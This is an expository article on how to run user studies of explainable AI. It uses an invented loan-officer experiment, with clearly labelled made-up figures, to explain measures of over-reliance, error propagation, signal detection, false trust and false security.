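The vendor has probably not run a user study. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in the research database Scopus. Only 253 had phrases such as "human experiment" or "user evaluation" in the title or abstract. The researchers read those and found that 128, or 0.7 per cent of the total, had tested an explanation method on people.

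The true share is probably higher than the "fewer than 1%" figure, because the search terms that Suh and colleagues print do not include "user study", a common name for this kind of test. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, analysed 607 explainable AI papers with user studies, nearly five times as many as Suh and colleagues found. Suh and colleagues also cite a survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, about a fifth of which evaluated their methods with users. Tests on people are still uncommon in every count.

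Many of the existing studies are also weak. Of the 128 papers, 13 did not report how many people took part. Many measured only whether people thought the method was explainable, or whether they preferred it to an alternative with obvious flaws. Pičulin and colleagues found that most user studies lacked features such as a baseline or a placebo explanation, and that their participants and settings were not much like real ones. Without a baseline, researchers cannot separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the AI's answer. In the tutoring study by Chen and colleagues, the answer caused most of the harm.

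### One study for all three harms

Suppose the bank recruits 400 loan officers and splits them at random into four groups of 100. Each officer reads 20 past applications from people who received loans, so the bank knows who repaid. She first predicts on her own whether the applicant repaid. Then, depending on her group, she does one of the following before giving a final answer:

- She looks at the application again without help.
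- She sees the AI's prediction.
- She sees the AI's prediction with a placebo explanation.
- She sees the AI's prediction with a real explanation.

At the end, all four groups judge ten new applications without the AI.

A real explanation might say that the applicant's five months in the job added most to the risk. The placebo should match it in length and layout, and might say that the applicant's overall profile put the risk above the bank's limit. For a heatmap, the placebo can be random colouring. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people judging whether hotel reviews were fake accepted the AI's answers more often with a random heatmap than with no explanation.

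The difference between officers working alone and officers who see only the prediction is the effect of the advice. Any further difference between seeing only the prediction and seeing the placebo comes from seeing something that looks like an explanation. The difference between the placebo and the real explanation comes from the real explanation's content.

The bank also needs a model with a known fault, such as mistaking a renamed employer for a new one, as in the loan case. The AI gets 10 of the 20 applications wrong, six because of a renamed employer and four through ordinary mistakes. Each folder contains payslips, so an officer who checks them can catch the planted fault. Some of the applications the AI gets right should come from people who really had just changed jobs. Otherwise officers could catch the fault by distrusting every short job tenure.

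The AI in the study is wrong half the time, which makes it much worse than any the bank would buy, because a realistic error rate would leave little to measure. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model was wrong and people were right on only 8.9 per cent of a large mixed set of questions. At that rate, each officer would meet fewer than two such cases in 20. The researchers can correct for the artificial error rate afterwards, because they measure behaviour separately on right and wrong answers. They should not tell officers which of the AI's answers were right until the end, or the officers will learn to ignore the AI.

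Palod and colleagues gave every participant the same four exam problems, plus four drawn at random for each person. The shared problems made the groups comparable, and the random ones kept the result from depending on a few hand-picked items.

Asking participants to decide before they see the AI's advice has become standard. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found that 20 used two or more steps. Without a first answer, a researcher can't tell whether the AI changed the officer's mind. But deciding first is also one of the cognitive forcing methods that Buçinca and colleagues tested, so the study will probably understate over-reliance in an interface that shows the advice immediately. If the bank plans to use such an interface, it should add a group that sees the advice from the start.

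The following results are invented. Each group makes 1,000 final judgements on applications the AI gets right and 1,000 on those it gets wrong. Officers working alone don't see the AI's answer, so for them "accepted" means they gave the same answer as the AI.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 700 | 400 |
| AI answer | 820 | 580 |
| AI answer and placebo | 850 | 640 |
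| AI answer and explanation | 880 | 670 |

For simplicity, suppose that first answers were the same in every group. In 300 of the 1,000 cases where the AI was right, the officer first disagreed with it and so was wrong. In 600 of the 1,000 cases where the AI was wrong, the officer first disagreed with it and was right. Officers who agreed with the AI from the start kept their answer.

### Errors passed on, and errors that stay

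The basic measure of error propagation is the number of extra mistakes people make on the AI's wrong cases:

errors passed on = error rate with AI − error rate alone, both on cases the AI gets wrong

This is the rise in *w* in the formula for the final error rate. Officers working alone made mistakes on 40 per cent of these cases. Seeing the AI's bare answer raised that to 58 per cent, so 18 points of error came from the AI. The rise was 24 points with the placebo explanation and 27 with the real one. Of those 27 points, 18 come from the answer, six from the appearance of an explanation and three from its content.

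The three-point difference could easily be due to chance. Some officers are more trusting than others, so ten judgements by one officer carry less information than ten by ten officers. A common correction divides the number of judgements *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the number per person and *ρ* measures how alike one person's judgements are. If *ρ* is 0.1, the 1,000 judgements in a group carry about as much information as 526 independent ones, and the margin of error for a difference between two groups is about six points. The study would need about 750 officers per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of three points, whereas the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed averaged 309 people in total.

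To show whether officers have learned the AI's fault, the study has to test them without the AI, so five of the ten unaided applications at the end should come from people whose employer had changed its name. Suppose officers wrongly predict default in 33 per cent of these five if they never saw the AI, 39 per cent if they saw its bare answers, 40 per cent if they saw placebos and 47 per cent if they saw explanations. The 14 extra points in the explanation group, compared with officers who never saw the AI, are errors that these officers now make by themselves. The other five new applications show whether they have become worse at everything or have picked up this particular mistake.

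The final test should also ask officers to write down how they would judge an application, as Spitzer and colleagues did with architectural styles, because an officer may judge all ten applications correctly and still write that short tenure is the surest sign of a bad borrower.

### Three figures for the same over-reliance

The simplest measure of over-reliance is the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accept, which is 67 per cent in the explanation group. This figure includes 400 cases in which the officer had made the same mistake before seeing the AI's answer. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) argues that such cases can't show whether the officer relied on the AI, because nobody can tell which of them the final answer came from. The paper also sees an ethical difference between a doctor who gave up a correct diagnosis because of the AI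 and one who would have missed it anyway.

They therefore count only the cases in which the person and the AI first disagree and one of them is right, and they report two figures:

relative AI reliance = cases where the person switched to the AI's right answer ÷ cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = cases where the person kept her right answer ÷ cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

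In the explanation group, officers switched to the AI's answer in 180 of the 300 cases where they were wrong and the AI was right, so relative AI reliance is 60 per cent. They kept their own answer in 330 of the 600 cases where they were right and the AI was wrong, so relative self-reliance is 55 per cent. Both measures would be 100 per cent for someone who always chose correctly between her own answer and the AI's.

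| Per cent | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| AI answer | 40 | 70 |
| AI answer and placebo | 50 | 60 |
| AI answer and explanation | 60 | 55 |

Studies need to report relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance together, because a gain in the first can hide a loss in the second. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations with examples led to higher relative AI reliance than explanations that only scored features. But people who received examples also had lower relative self-reliance than people who received no explanation, so they were more likely to abandon their own correct answers.

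Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Each person classified 16 reviews before and after seeing an AI's answer, which was wrong half the time. Half of the people also saw a LIME explanation that highlighted the words behind the answer. Relative AI reliance was 38.9 per cent with highlights and 29.6 per cent without, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Relative self-reliance was 69.5 per cent with highlights and 71.9 per cent without, which was not a significant difference. The highlights therefore seem to have helped people accept good advice without making them much more likely to accept bad advice. Ratings of trust were almost identical in the two groups, so a trust survey would not have detected the change.

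The paired measures leave out cases where the officer and the AI initially agree, so they miss one kind of harm. When an AI confirms an officer's mistake, it may stop her from having second thoughts. The bank can estimate this harm by comparing officers who used the AI with those who worked alone, because both groups looked at each application twice. If officers working alone often corrected their mistakes on the second look and officers whose mistakes the AI confirmed did not, the AI has done harm.

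Researchers also calculate over-reliance with different denominators. Raees and Papangelis define it as the number of right answers that people changed to wrong ones because of the AI, divided by all cases of initial disagreement. Officers in the explanation group changed 270 right answers and had initially disagreed with the AI 900 times, so by this definition their over-reliance was 30 per cent. It is 67 per cent if measured as the share of wrong AI answers accepted, and 45 per cent if measured as one minus relative self-reliance. A vendor could truthfully quote any of these figures, so comparing percentages across papers is pointless unless both papers print their formulas.

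Asking people how much they rely on the AI is a poor substitute for any of these measures. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their own reliance had a correlation of only 0.425 with how often they followed the AI, so the ratings accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in behaviour.

### Telling right from wrong, or agreeing more

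The explanation made the officers accept more right answers and more wrong ones. It may have made them better judges of the AI's answers, or only more willing to agree. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, separates the two. Let *H* be the share of right answers accepted and *F* the share of wrong answers accepted. Then:

*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

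*c* = −½ × [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

Here z converts a proportion to a position on the bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The first measure, *d′*, measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, and it is zero for someone who accepts both equally often. The second, *c*, measures how readily they agree overall, and it is zero for someone with no bias either way and negative for someone who tends to say yes.

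For the explanation group, z(0.88) is 1.18 and z(0.67) is 0.44. That gives a *d′* of 0.74 and a *c* of −0.81.

| | *d′* (telling right from wrong) | *c* (readiness to agree) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.78 | −0.14 |
| AI answer | 0.71 | −0.56 |
| AI answer and placebo | 0.68 | −0.70 |
| AI answer and explanation | 0.74 | −0.81 |

The values of *d′* are almost the same, while *c* falls steadily. Officers who never saw the AI already match its right answers more often than its wrong ones, because of their own knowledge. Officers who saw the explanation tell right answers from wrong ones no better than this group does. The explanation mainly made them more willing to agree with the AI. If an explanation had linked the tenure figure to the payslips, officers might have accepted 86 per cent of the right answers and only 35 per cent of the wrong ones, which would have given a *d′* of 1.47.

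In the exam experiment by Palod and colleagues, readers of the reasoning trace and readers of two-sided arguments judged equally accurately. Applying the same calculation to the published figures gives a *d′* of about 0.57 for the trace and 0.54 for the two-sided arguments, and a *c* of −0.42 and −0.19, respectively. The two texts helped about equally, but the trace made readers more inclined to agree.

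*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised a combined score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode 40.0 per cent of the AI's wrong advice without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, and the difference was not significant. The paper warns that the higher score is not evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong. Xu and colleagues showed people a model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on the questions where the model was least sure. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the model had been right, but by only 5.3 points when it had been wrong, which was not a significant gain.

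Signal detection formulas assume that right and wrong answers form two bell curves of equal width, and they give no finite *d′* for anyone who accepts all or none of the answers in a category. This will happen often with only ten cases of each kind per officer, so researchers should fit one model to the whole group, allowing for differences between officers, instead of averaging individual *d′* values.

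### Why false trust depends on the AI

False trust, the measure that Palod and colleagues reported, answers a question a manager might well ask, namely what share of the predictions her staff have approved is mistaken. But it depends on how often the AI is right as well as on what people do. If *a* is the AI's accuracy, then:

false trust = (1 − *a*) × *F* ÷ [*a* × *H* + (1 − *a*) × *F*]

For the explanation group at 50 per cent accuracy, this gives 0.335 ÷ 0.775, or 43.2 per cent. The table shows what happens if the officers behave the same way with more accurate AIs.

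| False trust, per cent | AI right 50% of the time | AI right 80% of the time | AI right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answer | 41.4 | 15.0 | 3.6 |
| AI answer and placebo | 43.0 | 15.8 | 3.8 |
| AI answer and explanation | 43.2 | 16.0 | 3.9 |
| Someone who accepts everything | 50.0 | 20.0 | 5.0 |

With the explanation, false trust falls from 43 to 3.9 per cent, although the officers still accept 67 of every 100 wrong answers. A vendor could cite the 3.9 per cent as proof that users are careful, but someone who accepted every answer without reading it would score 5 per cent. False trust is rare with a nearly perfect AI whatever people do, so Palod and colleagues fixed the AI's accuracy at 50 per cent. They note that someone who rejected every answer would have the lowest false trust, so studies should also report the share of right answers that people accept.

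Overall accuracy also depends on the AI's accuracy, as the formula for the final error rate implies. In the study, officers with the explanation are right 60.5 per cent of the time and officers alone 65 per cent. If the AI were right 80 per cent of the time, the same behaviour would give 77 and 68 per cent. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) likewise treat reliance and decision quality as separate measures.

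These projections assume that people accept the same share of answers however accurate the AI is, which is unlikely. A bank that expects to buy an AI with 90 per cent accuracy should therefore run a smaller second study at that accuracy to see how much people's behaviour changes.

### Relying too much, or being unable to tell

Guo and colleagues object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance as accepting the AI's right answers and rejecting its wrong ones. This definition mixes two problems that need different remedies. A person might follow the AI too often overall, or follow it the right number of times but in the wrong cases. The definition also treats a mistake as equally serious whether the AI was almost as likely as the person to be right or far less likely.

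Their alternative compares people with an ideal decision-maker who knows how likely the AI and the person each are to be right, given everything visible in the case, but can choose only between the person's first answer and the AI's. The ideal decision-maker's score is the benchmark. The baseline is the score of the better of two simple policies, always following the AI or always following the person. The benchmark minus the baseline is the most that combining the person's and the AI's answers could gain. People's reliance level is how often they follow the AI when its answer differs from their first answer.

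Guo and colleagues then calculate how well the ideal decision-maker would do if she had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real people did but could choose the best cases for it. The benchmark minus this score is the reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom. This score minus what people actually achieved is the discrimination loss, which comes from following the AI in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the difference between benchmark and baseline, but plain percentage points are easier to read.

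In the invented study, suppose first that the ideal officer can always tell whether the officer or the AI is right. Of the 2,000 cases, she gets 700 right because both are right, 300 by following the AI and 600 by sticking with the officer, which makes 1,600, or 80 per cent. She gets the other 400 wrong because both are wrong. She follows the AI in 300 of the 900 disagreements, or 33 per cent.

| | Followed the AI in disagreements | Best score at that rate | Actual score | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
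|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI answer | 33% | 80.0% | 62.0% | 0 points | 18.0 points |
| AI answer and placebo | 43% | 75.5% | 60.5% | 4.5 points | 15.0 points |
| AI answer and explanation | 50% | 72.5% | 60.5% | 7.5 points | 12.0 points |

Officers who saw only the AI's answer followed it exactly as often as they should have, so their whole loss is discrimination loss, which comes from following the AI in the wrong cases. Telling them to be more sceptical would not help. The explanation group has a smaller discrimination loss, but this is partly mechanical, because someone who always followed the AI would have none.

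No real officer can always tell who is right, so this benchmark is too demanding. Guo and colleagues treat such a calculation as an upper limit and pair it with a lower limit, found by grouping similar cases so that the ideal decision-maker cannot memorise the answers. For the bank, a fairer ideal officer would know only what is in the folder. Suppose that in 400 of the 600 disagreements where the AI was wrong, the payslips show that the employer was renamed. In the other 500 disagreements, nothing in the folder shows who is right, but the AI is right in 300. The ideal officer would reject the AI's advice in the 400 and follow it in the 500, or 56 per cent of disagreements. She would score 70 per cent.

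By this standard, the officers with explanations relied on the AI slightly too little, following it 50 per cent of the time. Their reliance loss is half a point and their discrimination loss is nine points. The same behaviour can therefore count as over-reliance or under-reliance, depending on what a study assumes people could have known, but the fairer assumption makes it clearer that the officers followed the AI in the wrong cases.

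Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they applied their method to the law school questions from Bansal and colleagues. People followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but nearly all of their loss came from accepting its answers in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues suggest that explanations should show people where the AI tends to succeed or fail, instead of only describing how it reached its answer. They also reanalyzed the hotel review experiment by Lai and Tan. There, the AI was so much better than people that even an ideal decision-maker gained almost nothing by also consulting people, so the experiment had little chance of showing that people and AI do better together.

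A bank can check for this before it recruits participants. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proposes calculating the best score possible with the available information and comparing it with the best score possible without looking at individual cases. If the two are close, no explanation can help much. The paper also proves that an explanation computed only from the case details and the AI's answer adds nothing for an ideal reader who already has both. Such an explanation can help real people only by making information they already have easier to use, as the drawn route did in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues. The paper also cites a review of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, about half of which provided explanations. The review found that explanations did not significantly improve decisions.

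### Measuring false security

The officers' decisions about individual applicants don't show whether they would approve the system or stop checking it, so the bank can add three measurements that do. To interpret them, it needs another 300 officers, 100 for each kind of display, working with a sound version of the model retrained on correct employment records. The figures in the table are again invented.

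| | AI answer | Placebo | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted score on ten questions about the model | 6.4 | 7.2 | 8.1 |
| Actual score | 5.6 | 5.5 | 6.2 |
| Would approve the faulty model | 45% | 58% | 66% |
| Would approve the sound model | 60% | 73% | 82% |
| Opened the payslips when the employer had changed its name | 62% | 52% | 41% |
| Independent tests bought, out of three | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

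The gap between felt and real understanding needs both on the same scale, which the ratings and test scores that Chromik and colleagues collected were not. The bank should ask officers how many of ten questions about the model they expect to answer correctly, and then ask the questions, for instance whether the model would refuse a given applicant. Then:

overestimation = predicted score − actual score

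Officers overestimate their scores by 1.9 questions with the explanation and by 0.8 with only the answer. They also understand slightly more with the explanation, so the bank should report their estimated and actual scores as well as the difference. The difference alone would not distinguish an explanation that inflates confidence from one that leaves people equally confident but teaches them less.

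To measure approval, researchers ask each officer whether the bank should use the model for real applicants. The explanation raises approval of the faulty model by 21 points and of the sound model by 22, so the officers favor the system more but are no better at judging it. A good explanation would widen the gap in approval between the two versions, which stays at about 15 points here.

Before the approval question, officers should describe in their own words how the model works and anything that worried them. Correll and colleagues did this with their discriminatory bar exam model, then sorted the written answers by whether people noticed a problem with race or gender and whether they thought important information was missing. Recording requests for missing information is useful because someone who asks for more information is less likely to approve a system blindly. Asking directly whether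 the model treats renamed employers correctly would reveal the fault.

The closest measure of false security is whether people keep checking. Researchers can record which folders officers open. They can also give each officer three dollars and offer her three independent tests of the model at a dollar each, such as a comparison of its past predictions with actual repayments. She keeps whatever she doesn't spend. Researchers charge for the tests because nearly everyone would ask for free ones. In the invented results, officers who see the explanation buy about half as many tests as officers who see only the answer, and they open the payslips less often in cases where the payslips would have exposed the fault.

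People may check less because an explanation saves them time, as seems to have happened in the fact-checking study by Warren and colleagues. Fewer checks are therefore not always a sign of false security. The bank should worry when checks fall and people accept a larger share of the wrong answers. It should also record how much people use explanations separately from how much they use the evidence. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who used explanations more reported relying on the AI more, while people who used the underlying evidence more reported relying on the AI less.

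### What needs field or long-term data

The final unaided test comes minutes after the officers last used the AI, so it cannot show whether false lessons last. To find out, the bank would have to retest the same officers after a few weeks and again after several months, and keep a comparison group that does not use the AI in the meantime. Measuring gradual loss of skill requires the same design. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers rarely measure this loss, and that most experiments measure reliance in one-off interactions, although people may change how much they rely on a system as they get to know it. Twenty of the 22 experiments they reviewed used novices, and seven used a simulated AI. The bank's study avoids both weaknesses, but its officers still know that nobody will lose a loan because of their answers.

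A study of individuals can only measure attitudes and habits that might lead an organisation into false security. To test whether explanations reduce checking, the bank could introduce them in a randomly chosen half of its branches, and in the rest a year later. It would then compare how many refusals each branch re-examines from scratch, how many hours it spends on testing, and how long it takes to find errors. The bank could also add invented applications with known right answers to the queue, to see whether staff catch faults when they don't know they are being tested. If the branches with explanations tested less and found errors later, that would be evidence that the explanations had created false security.

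Field data could also show that explanations change very little. A 2026 paper, also titled *Position*, argues from recent research papers and a survey of practitioners that explanations rarely influence real work and that people often generate and discard them. An explanation that nobody reads cannot persuade an officer to accept a wrong answer, but knowing that it exists may still reassure a risk committee.

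*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* explains that conversations with a language model don't fit the design well. An officer may ask the model several questions and adopt part of an argument but reject its conclusion, so no single moment counts as accepting its answer. The paper proposes tracking how a person's position changes from turn to turn, and comparing her draft with the final text to see how much of the model's wording she kept. Where no answer is clearly right, as with career advice, it suggests judging reliance by whether the person achieved what she wanted, which may take days or weeks to become clear. Researchers would then have to separate the effect of the advice from other influences during that time, most easily by randomly assigning some people to have no access to the model.
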